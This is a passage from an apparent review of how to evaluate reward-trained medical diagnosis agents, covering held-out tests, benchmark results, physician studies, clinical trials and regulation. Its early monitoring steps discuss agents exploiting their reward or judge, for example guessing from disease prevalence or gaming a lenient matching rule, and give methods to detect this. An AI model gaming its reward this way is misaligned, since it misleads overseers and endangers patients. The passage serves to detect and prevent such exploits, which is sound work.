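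3. Test the evidence separately from the diagnosis. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026) gives the history that an agent gathered to a second model, which never changes, and has that model make the diagnosis. If the agent's own accuracy rises while the second model does worse with the agent's histories, the agent may be guessing from how common each disease is.

4. Report results by risk group, using one rollout per case, as in real use. Count missed emergencies in the high-risk group, and unnecessary tests and referrals in the low-risk group. An agent that treats everyone as an emergency will look excellent on the first count and terrible on the second.

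5. Have physicians read about 30 high-reward rollouts at each major checkpoint, without seeing the reward. Successful exploits earn high rewards, so this is where they should be easiest to find. If 10% of these rollouts contain an exploit, a sample of 30 will include at least one 96% of the time. The physicians should ask whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the agent stopped too early, and whether the list contains vague or impossible entries. They should also read some low-reward rollouts, in case the reward is punishing good work.

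6. Decide in advance when to stop. Good reasons include a clear rise in missed emergencies, two checkpoints in a row at which the reward rises but the independent judge's score doesn't, or the same exploit in more than one of the 30 rollouts. Then return to the last checkpoint that passed and fix the cause before continuing. A misleading reward needs a new formula, an exploitable judge needs new instructions or a replacement, and a failure on rare emergencies usually needs more such cases in training. In Murphy and Saenz's prescription task, stopping the run with credit at the early checkpoint would have kept the high-risk performance that it later lost.

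## Testing on cases kept out of training

If a developer uses monitoring cases to decide when to stop training, the agent's score on those cases is slightly too high. The final test therefore needs cases that had no influence on training, the choice of checkpoint or the judge's instructions. The score also depends on what the agent has to do. On the same 1,507 outside cases, DiagAgent was right 92.57% of the time when Qiu and colleagues gave it a finished work-up, and 63.84% when it had to choose the medical tests itself.

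### Setting up the test

1. Split the cases by patient, so that all of one person's hospital stays go to training or all go to testing. Then hold back at least one whole hospital, because an agent can learn a hospital's ordering habits and its names for diseases. Within the test hospital, use patients who arrived after the last training case, since tests and treatments change. (MIMIC-IV allows only a rough split by date, because its curators shifted each patient's dates.)
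2. Find out whether any model involved could have seen the cases before. This includes the agent's base model and every rival. The safest cases are those published after the latest training cutoff. For older ones, give the model the first half of the report and see whether it continues word for word. A model that fails this check may still have seen the case, so also compare accuracy on cases from before and after the cutoff.
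3. Search the agent's own databases for the test cases.
4. Write down what counts as a match, and what happens to a badly formatted answer, before looking at any results.
5. Score the answers with a judge that played no part in training, and give it newly written instructions.
6. Report the number of cases and a 95% interval with every accuracy, and break the results down by disease and by risk group. For an accuracy p on n cases, the interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 2.5 points with 1,000 cases and by 16 points with 25.

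Published tests follow these steps only in part. Qiu and colleagues tested DiagAgent on case reports from after January 2025. Its base model came out in September 2024, so it can't have memorized them, but some of the models it was compared with are newer and could have memorized them. Qiu and colleagues also used a different judge for testing, but gave it the same instructions as the training judge. If DiagAgent had learned to exploit the rule that accepts added complications, it would keep that advantage in the test.

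Zheng and colleagues fixed their strict matching rule for Deep-DxSearch in advance. It gives 0 to any answer in the wrong format, which probably favors an agent that practised the format throughout training. One of their outside test sets, Mendeley, dates from June 2025, which they argue rules out earlier exposure. The date protects against memorized rows, but the dataset's links between diseases and symptoms come from existing literature, which a model may have seen in training.

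The agent's search tool is a bigger worry. Deep-DxSearch can search 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, and many of its test cases come from published case reports, so a search could return the abstract of the report behind a test case, possibly with the diagnosis in its title. Zheng and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the stored patient records but describe no similar step for abstracts.

### How Qiu and colleagues built DiagBench

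DiagBench, the benchmark used to score DiagAgent, has 750 cases from MIMIC-IV and 1,507 from other sources. The outside cases are 631 published case reports, 379 transcribed medical notes and 497 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, who make up a third of the outside cases. As with the training cases, a language model extracted a reference work-up from each record. Qiu and colleagues also discarded outside cases with internal contradictions, and a physician checked every recommended test.

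Qiu and colleagues started with 3,000 case reports and kept about a fifth. Reports of patients with several serious illnesses were hard to convert, so the reports they kept are probably simpler than average. For the outside cases, they told the model to include only laboratory tests, microbiology and radiology in the reference work-up. This excludes electrocardiograms, so the reference work-up for the man with chest pain would have to leave out his first test.

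They then tested the models in two settings. In the single-decision setting, the model receives all the results from the reference work-up and must diagnose at once. In the complete work-up setting, it orders tests from the simulator DiagGym and decides when to stop.

| Model, on the 1,507 outside cases | Single decision | Complete work-up | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent-14B | 92.57% | 63.84% | 6.88 |
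| Baichuan-M1 | 90.78% | 49.83% | 2.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.86% | 60.12% | 3.72 |
| GPT-4o | 87.06% | 54.35% | 3.12 |

Most of DiagAgent's 29-point drop probably comes from having to find the evidence itself. A model given the reference work-up only has to interpret tests chosen by another model that already knew the diagnosis. Some of the drop may also come from the simulator, if its results are less informative than the recorded ones.

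Systems also rank differently on single decisions than on complete work-ups. Baichuan-M1, a medical model, came second of 14 systems on single decisions but 13th on complete work-ups, where it usually stopped after two or three turns. Testing only single decisions would have made it look nearly as good as DiagAgent.

DiagAgent leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.7 points in complete work-ups. Their 95% intervals overlap (61.4% to 66.3% for DiagAgent, 57.7% to 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 4), but if the two results are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 7.2 points. The lead is therefore probably real, though it could be very small. It also varies by source.

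| Source | Cases | DiagAgent-14B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | 631 | 53.9% | 49.5% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Transcribed notes | 379 | 64.9% | 57.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Synthetic patients | 497 | 76.4% | 76.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

The synthetic patients raise every model's average and make DiagAgent's lead look smaller. Without them, DiagAgent's accuracy in complete work-ups is about 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4's is about 52%. Both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are well behind the models available now, so a hospital can't use DiagAgent's lead over them to decide which system to use today.

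DiagAgent also orders more tests. On the outside cases, it ordered 57% of the tests in the reference work-up, compared with 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. But about three quarters of the tests it ordered weren't in the reference. Some of these may have been sensible alternatives, but in a real hospital somebody would have to pay for them and the patient would have to undergo them.

### What the physician rubrics add

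For 399 of the cases, physicians also wrote criteria for a good work-up, about eight per case. Two physicians wrote them independently, a third reviewed them, and a fourth gave each a weight from 0 to 10. GPT-4o checks which criteria the agent's rollout meets, and the score is the share of available points earned. Unlike diagnostic accuracy or test F1, these criteria can reward doing things in the right order or ruling out a dangerous alternative.

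In one published example, about a man with an infected leg, DiagAgent earns 49 of 54 points. These include 8 for ordering a wound culture after finding raised neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and 7 for checking whether the infection has reached the blood. It loses points for not considering a clot or antibiotic resistance.

But the neutrophils were normal. DiagGym returned 63.3%, with a normal range of 34% to 71% printed beside it. The agent called this elevated, and GPT-4o gave it full marks, including 4 points for interpreting the laboratory results correctly. The physicians had presumably written the criteria with the recorded results in mind, while the agent saw simulated ones. When the results differ from those a rubric was written for, an answer can earn marks for a mistake, so developers who combine rubrics with a simulator should check for this.

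DiagAgent scored 50.3% on the outside cases, compared with 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. On MIMIC-IV, DiagAgent scored only 32.9%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the modest scores to the fact that the physicians also gave points for urgent treatment, which the agent never learned to provide. DiagAgent's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is much larger here than in accuracy, which suggests that its work-ups are better than its diagnoses alone would indicate. Such criteria are hard to judge, though. On 100 of them, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three physicians 96% of the time, but with one of the three only 62% of the time.

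### Deep-DxSearch at a hospital it hadn't trained on

Zheng and colleagues report that Deep-DxSearch is 22.7% more accurate on average than the second-best model, but the leads they report for separate groups of cases are smaller.

| Test cases | Deep-DxSearch | Rival | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases, same sources as training | 42.2% | 23.0% (DeepSeek-R1) | 19.2 |
| Rare diseases, same sources as training | 52.5% | 34.0% (DeepSeek-R1) | 18.5 |
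| Mendeley, common diseases | 52.7% | 46.9% (MedRAG) | 5.8 |
| Xinhua Hospital, rare diseases | 46.3% | 45.1% (MAC) | 1.2 |

None of these reaches 22.7 points, so the headline figure may be a relative improvement or an average over other comparisons. The lead shrinks sharply on sources that supplied no training cases, and almost disappears at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. The comparison there is with MAC, a system in which several copies of a language model discuss the case in the roles of different doctors.

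The Xinhua test has 798 cases, so Deep-DxSearch got about 370 right and MAC about 360. If the two systems had diagnosed separate groups of patients, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.457 × 0.543 / 798), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval for Deep-DxSearch's lead would run from −3.7 to +6.1 points, which is too wide to tell which system is better.

Both systems diagnosed the same patients, which allows a more sensitive comparison based only on the cases that one system got right and the other got wrong. A difference of 10 cases would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 25 such cases, or 3% of the total. Two systems this different would surely have more. With 200 such cases, the interval for the difference would run from about −2.3 to +4.7 points. If such cases occurred at the same rate in a larger test, reliably detecting a true lead of 1.2 points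 would take about 14,000 patients.

A test on 798 cases is too small to distinguish 46.3% from 45.1%, but it does rule out a lead close to the 18.5 points that Deep-DxSearch had on rare diseases from familiar sources.

The Xinhua cases weren't completely new to the system either. Zheng and colleagues randomly picked 798 of the hospital's 5,820 usable cases for the test and let the agent search the rest during it. This is a reasonable model of how a hospital might use the agent, since a hospital could load its own records, but it doesn't show how the agent would do at a hospital without such records. MAC apparently had no access to the searchable cases. Some test patients may also have had another record among them.

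A better way to measure what reinforcement learning contributed is to compare the agent with the same base model using the same search tools. Zheng and colleagues did this on the Xinhua cases with Baichuan-M2, which scored 27.6% by itself, 35.8% with the tools, and 39.3% with the tools after reinforcement learning. The tools clearly helped, and the further gain of 3.5 points is encouraging, but with 798 cases the confidence interval for that gain includes zero unless the two versions made mostly the same mistakes.

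Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at the new hospital, lowering the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 17.5% to 9.6%, a drop too large to be chance. An agent trained by reinforcement learning at least seems less likely to lose accuracy when used at another hospital.

Sample size also matters when test cases come from the same sources as the training cases. For RareBench, a rare-disease collection, Zheng and colleagues report a total of 277 training and test cases in one place and 798 in another. They used a quarter for testing, so the test set had either about 69 cases or about 200. An accuracy of 71.4% is uncertain by plus or minus 11 points with 69 cases and 6 points with 200.

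### MAI-DxO and MIRA

Two large tests, from 2025 and 2026, compared agents with physicians on published or real cases. We can't learn much about reinforcement learning from either, because both agents seem to rely on prompting existing language models.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues described Microsoft's MAI-DxO in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive cases. The agent starts with a short description and requests findings, and a second language model with access to the full report supplies them. If the report lacks a requested test result, the second model generates a plausible one. MAI-DxO has a general language model play a panel of doctors, including one who keeps the list of possible diseases, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches costs. Microsoft did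 not use reinforcement learning to train MAI-DxO on these cases.

MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 20% for generalist physicians. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system, on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. Each patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a clot in the lungs. MIRA questions a simulated patient, who may use only the history in the doctor's notes, and has 11 tools for ordering tests, prescribing drugs and arranging admission. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), reviewers of an earlier draft describe MIRA as built on OpenAI's GPT-4o family and guided by a system prompt.

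MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed only 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis, but its accuracy was 77.6% for urinary tract infections and 72.4% for pneumonia. Without the appendicitis cases, its overall accuracy would be about 85%, so the overall figure depends on the mix of diseases in the test set.

Physicians then worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulated system. MIRA was right in 87.8% of them, four board-certified physicians in 78.1%, and a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians in 71.1%.

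### How fair the comparisons with physicians were

Ferber and colleagues gave MIRA and the physicians the same cases, the same simulated patient and the same tools. Using the discharge diagnosis as the reference handicaps both sides about equally, since that diagnosis may rest on tests from later in the stay. These are strengths, and the difference between MIRA and the board-certified physicians (about 30 cases) is very unlikely to be due to which patients happened to be chosen.

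The 30-case difference could still be partly due to which physicians were chosen. The statistical test treats the 311 cases as the sample, but only four physicians diagnosed them in the board-certified group. If they shared the cases equally, each diagnosed about 78, and one physician who did 20 percentage points worse than the others would account for about 16 of the 30 cases. Ferber and colleagues added this group after reviewers objected that the draft compared the agent only with the mixed group and asked for board-certified emergency physicians. The addition makes the published comparison considerably stronger.

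The working conditions probably favored the agent as well. Physicians normally see and touch the patient, but in the simulation they had to request a physical examination. They did so in 87.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for MIRA. In practice, an emergency physician would be very unlikely to leave one in eight patients with suspected appendicitis or pneumonia unexamined. Some of these omissions may have occurred because the physicians were not used to practising medicine by typing requests into a simulated record. One reviewer said that the task suited an AI agent better than a human.

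Scoring rules can also create a difference where there is none. In the draft, the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines and the physicians 5.1%. The agent was instructed to list every drug, but physicians often wrote "continue home meds", which is normal practice, and the program scored this as no match. The diagnosis scores didn't have this problem.

For MAI-DxO, the main question is whether generalists are the right comparison. The journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist who saw such a patient would normally consult a specialist. The physicians in the test also had to work without search engines or reference books, so their 20% score probably understates how well they would do in practice.

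Neither study includes the treating physicians in the comparison. Their conclusions became the reference diagnoses, so they would score 100% by definition.

### What old cases can't show

Suppose an agent sends the man with chest pain straight to a CT scan, but his doctors had waited for blood tests first. The record contains only what happened after the doctors' choice. If the agent orders a test that nobody did, the program must either return no result, as in the draft of MIRA (which answered "N/A"), or generate a made-up one, as the MAI-DxO simulation does. Neither shows what the test would have found. Even if every result were real, the order of tests could matter, because a patient's condition changes while he waits.

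Missing information is harder to notice. A doctor's note contains answers to the questions the doctor asked, usually written down after the doctor had begun to form a diagnosis. MIRA's simulated patient sticks to that history very reliably, so a question the original doctor never thought to ask gets no useful answer, and an agent can't find an overlooked cause by asking about it. The note may also leave out things the doctor noticed and acted on, such as the patient looking gray and frightened.

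The choice of cases hides other errors. Every patient in the MIRA test was ill enough to be admitted and had one of eight known diseases, and one reviewer noted that the researchers had left out patients with an ambiguous diagnosis. The test therefore can't measure how often the agent would admit a healthy person or name a definite disease when the right answer is "unknown".

Old cases also can't show whether the agent would have changed what happened to the patient. If an agent had diagnosed the man with the torn aorta an hour earlier than his doctors did, it might have saved his life, or it might have made no difference because no surgeon was free. An agent that agreed with his doctors in every detail would score 100% without helping him.

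## Testing with clinicians and patients

An agent helps a patient only if it changes what someone, usually a clinician, does. In the weakest studies of this, physicians read the agent's answers. In stronger studies, physicians diagnose past cases with and without the agent, the agent runs during real care without clinicians seeing its output, or it talks to patients under supervision. The strongest studies compare outcomes for patients treated with and without it. Agents trained with rewards for diagnosis have rarely been tested beyond the first two kinds of study, and no published randomized trial seems to have tested one on patient outcomes.

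### Physicians reading the agent's work

The blinded preferences for ResidencyRL came from this kind of study, as did the evidence for Doctor-R1, for which two licensed physicians picked the best of several anonymized conversations. Lai and colleagues still call Doctor-R1 unsuitable for direct clinical use.

For Deep-DxSearch, three clinicians graded 942 steps from 110 cases. They rated 99.3% of the reasoning steps as valid or helpful, but physicians who graded whole work-ups found hallucinations in 33.3% of them. A work-up has about nine steps, so if 1% of steps had a problem, about 8% of work-ups would contain one. The step ratings were probably more lenient. The graders could also see the reference diagnosis, which a clinician using the agent couldn't.

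Reading many outputs can uncover rare, dangerous errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 outputs from African primary care and found strong reasoning about alternative diagnoses in 83% and major gaps in 1.6%. In one of the outputs with major gaps, the model didn't suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, even though she could have had an ectopic pregnancy.

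### Diagnosing with and without the agent

Zheng and colleagues also asked three physicians, with six, eight and more than ten years' experience, to diagnose 150 past cases. Fifty were cases of common diseases and 50 of rare diseases from the agent's training sources, and the other 50 were cases of rare diseases from Xinhua Hospital.

| Help | Right diagnosis, all 150 cases | Right diagnosis, 50 Xinhua cases |
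|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Deep-DxSearch | 69.1% | 67.3% |

Assuming every physician diagnosed every case, they were right 205, 274 and 311 times out of 450. The gain persisted on the Xinhua cases, where the agent's first answer was right only 46.3% of the time in the larger test. The physicians may have done better than the agent because it lists up to five diseases, from which they could pick the right one.

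Three physicians are too few to show how much a typical physician would gain. If the advantage of Deep-DxSearch over DeepSeek-R1 varied among the three with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the average physician would be about plus or minus 12 points, wider than the 8.2-point difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because no physician used the untrained base model with the same search tools.

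The physicians rated Deep-DxSearch higher than DeepSeek-R1 for transparency (4.2 against 3.3 out of 5) and clinical utility (4.5 against 3.2), but lower for time efficiency (2.0 against 4.0). Zheng and colleagues attribute the low rating to the time needed to review the evidence. However, their scoring guide defines time efficiency by how fast the system responds, and responses that take more than 30 seconds get a low score. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how long physicians needed to reach a diagnosis, which matters more in a busy clinic.

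In a larger study, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 physicians to diagnose five past cases each, using either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model trained similarly to these agents. Part of RaDaR's training used direct preference optimization. The model attempts a case four times, a program checks each diagnosis against the reference, and training makes the successful attempts more likely relative to the failed ones. This method has no numerical reward, but it also depends on matching the reference diagnosis.

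The 76 physicians who finished the trial were right in 49.4% of cases with RaDaR and 28.0% without it, and took about the same time either way. This is good evidence that the model helps physicians recognize rare diseases. But every case was a confirmed rare disease, so the trial couldn't measure how often RaDaR would lead a physician to suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one.

Trials with general models have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a second trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI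 alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students named the right disease first 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. Language models may help most when the person making the diagnosis knows little about the disease.

### When the advice is wrong

Physicians' average accuracy can rise even when some of them give up a right answer because the agent offered a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) using CORA, which adds a search tool and citations to a general model, Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether each citation supported that answer.

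The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer, though they had no way of knowing that.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
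| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations seem to help physicians notice a wrong answer when the cited source visibly fails to support it. When a citation appeared to support the wrong answer, physicians usually accepted it. The numbers in the second row are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. The cause is less certain. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the citation more generously. Every physician also saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

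*AI Consilium* also cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The same concern applies to Deep-DxSearch because its records of similar patients can make a wrong answer look convincing. The averages in the Deep-DxSearch study combine cases where the system's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

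Wrong advice can also make physicians too sure of themselves. When physicians in the RaDaR trial were wrong, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time with RaDaR and 27.1% without it. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of its diagnoses were both wrong and confident. The percentages work out to 60 of 180 diagnoses (33%) with RaDaR and 39 of 200 (20%) without it. Physicians who are confident in a wrong diagnosis have less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

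### Running silently beside real care

In a silent run, the agent works on current patients' information as it arrives, but their clinicians don't see its answers. The run shows how well the agent handles unedited records and how many false alarms it would raise, without putting the patients at risk.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on old records, giving RaDaR the records of 113 patients with rare diseases one visit at a time. In 61% of patients, RaDaR listed the final diagnosis before the doctors had documented any suspicion of it, and the average lead was 1.87 months. But RaDaR could list ten diseases at each visit, and patients averaged about 4.5 visits before anyone suspected the right one, so it had up to about 45 chances to name the disease, with no penalty for wrong suggestions. In a real silent run, most patients would have no rare disease, and each list could lead to pointless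 tests.

### Supervised use with patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit, and AMIE then listed possible diagnoses. The clinician received the conversation and the list before seeing the patient.

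A supervising physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused to review all the data. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3.6%. They stepped in with comments three times, once to rule out a possible emergency.

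Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the chart. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of 98 cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%. No test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. The clinicians had access to AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses that later counted as correct.

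AMIE also wrote management plans that neither patients nor clinicians saw, so this part of the study was effectively a silent run. Blinded physicians found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between these plans and the clinicians' own, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

The study shows that a closely supervised agent can interview patients in a real clinic, but not that AMIE helps them, because there was no comparison group. The patients were fairly low-risk, since staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

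*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to testing a reward-trained agent with patients. Feng and colleagues used GRPO to train DoctorAgent-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on simulated consultations, with rewards for diagnostic accuracy, gathering information and following the rules of the consultation. With real patients, it reached exactly the right diagnosis 70% of the time. Feng and colleagues call their results a definitive answer to whether such agents cope with unpredictable patients, which seems too strong. The figure is encouraging, but a match rate doesn't show whether the other 30% included dangerous mistakes, or whether the patients did better than they would have with ordinary care.

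### Randomized trials with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which ran in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see clinical officers with a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that comments on the officer's notes as they are written. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed urgent care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

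Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Any benefit is probably small.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, but patient outcomes didn't detectably improve. This may be partly because most primary care patients recover anyway, and partly because officers could copy the model's text, which would improve the notes more than the care itself.

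Clinicians also relied too little on AI advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert and judged its advice safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the experts considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified.

In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people each talked to one of five experimental agents, assigned at random. This design can show which agent is best, but not whether any of them improves on ordinary care. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a US trial by Google and the healthcare provider Included Health that will compare AI with ordinary care. The trial doesn't seem to have reported results yet.

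| System | Trained with rewards for diagnosis? | Strongest evidence with people |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-DxSearch | Yes | Three physicians, 150 past cases |
| DoctorAgent-RL | Yes | Match rate with real patients |
| RaDaR | Nearly: preferences based on the reference diagnosis | Randomized trial with physicians, past cases |
| CORA | No | 46 physicians, before and after advice |
| AMIE, as used in Boston | No, prompted Gemini 2.5 | 100 supervised patients, no comparison group |
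| AI Consult | No, prompted GPT-4o | Randomized trial, 9,691 patients |

The best evidence with patients therefore comes from prompted general models. Some of it, such as how clinicians react to advice, may also apply to reward-trained agents, but it doesn't cover errors that those agents might have learned from their reward.

### What regulators require

The US exemption for decision support relies partly on clinicians reviewing the basis for each recommendation. The CORA results suggest this review is a weak safeguard by itself, since physicians who reviewed a misleading citation often accepted the wrong answer. If the exemption doesn't cover an agent, its maker would generally need FDA authorization.

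The EU's AI Act requires risk management, good-quality data, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date should apply to AI in regulated medical devices, which must already meet the EU's device rules.

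Some tools fall outside device regulation. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so ethics committees and an independent safety board oversaw the trial.

### What a retrained agent needs

The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the Boston study because responses were slow. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but their results combine data from two systems. Agweyu and colleagues describe their own findings as a benchmark for one point in time, because models change so quickly.

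Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, since another week of training produces a different agent. In Murphy and Saenz's prescription task, further training raised the average reward while high-risk patients did worse. Two versions with similar average accuracy can also make very different errors. Suppose the old version is right in 800 of 1,000 test cases and the new one in 820. The new version may have fixed 20 errors and made no new ones, or fixed 120 and made 100 new ones. In the second case, clinicians who had learned when to distrust the old agent would have to relearn this for the new one.

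How much new evidence an agent needs should depend on what changed:

- After any change to the weights, instructions or search database, the developer reruns the locked test and a separate set of emergencies, and physicians read every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.
- If the agent now words its advice or presents its evidence differently, physicians repeat the assisted diagnosis study, including cases with wrong advice.
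- If the agent will see a new kind of patient or work with less supervision, it goes back to a silent run.

### A staged plan

The sizes and limits below are suggestions, and a hospital should fix its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | What to measure | Size | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians diagnose past cases with or without the agent | Accuracy with right and with wrong advice, confidence, time | About 40 physicians per group | Wrong advice makes physicians abandon right answers in more than a fifth of cases |
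| Silent run | Missed emergencies, false alarms, results by patient group | At least 181 emergencies | More than four missed emergencies |
| Supervised use | Interruptions, corrections, missed emergencies after eight weeks | 100 to 300 patients, with a pause after ten | Any dangerous advice that the supervisor had to correct |
| Randomized trial | Missed diagnoses, treatment failure, unnecessary tests and referrals | Depends on the outcome, as below | An independent board finds harm |

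The first stage should include deliberately wrong advice in perhaps a fifth of the cases, and this should be fully explained to the physicians afterwards. The RaDaR trial researchers calculated that 35 physicians per group would be enough to detect a 16-point difference in accuracy.

The test uses 181 emergencies to show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than 5%. With 59 emergencies, the agent would have to catch every one to pass, and an agent with a true miss rate of 2% would do so just 30% of the time. With 181, it may miss up to four, and the same agent would pass about 70% of the time. The silent run needs about 36,000 patients to include 181 emergencies if one patient in 200 has an emergency, or about 3,600 in a department where one in 20 does.

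A randomized trial of a rare missed diagnosis has to be much larger. Suppose clinicians miss a dangerous disease in 1 of every 1,000 patients and the agent would halve that. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000 patients

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the Kenyan researchers multiplied their sample size by 1.5. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients. With the same adjustments, this trial needs about 157,000 patients in total, consistent with their estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000. A smaller trial can measure treatment failure or time to the right diagnosis, but it can't show that the agent prevents rare disasters.

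Stopping rules for rare events are weak for the same reason. With equal groups, the board could pause the trial if at least 16 of the first 20 missed emergencies occur in the agent's group, which would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time. But this rule would trigger a pause 41% of the time if the agent tripled the number of missed emergencies, and only 15% of the time if it doubled them. The board should therefore also examine each missed emergency as it comes in to judge whether the agent's advice contributed, and hold its first full review after 1,000 patients, as in Kenya. The developer has to leave the agent unchanged during the trial, because patients treated with a retrained version would belong to a different trial.
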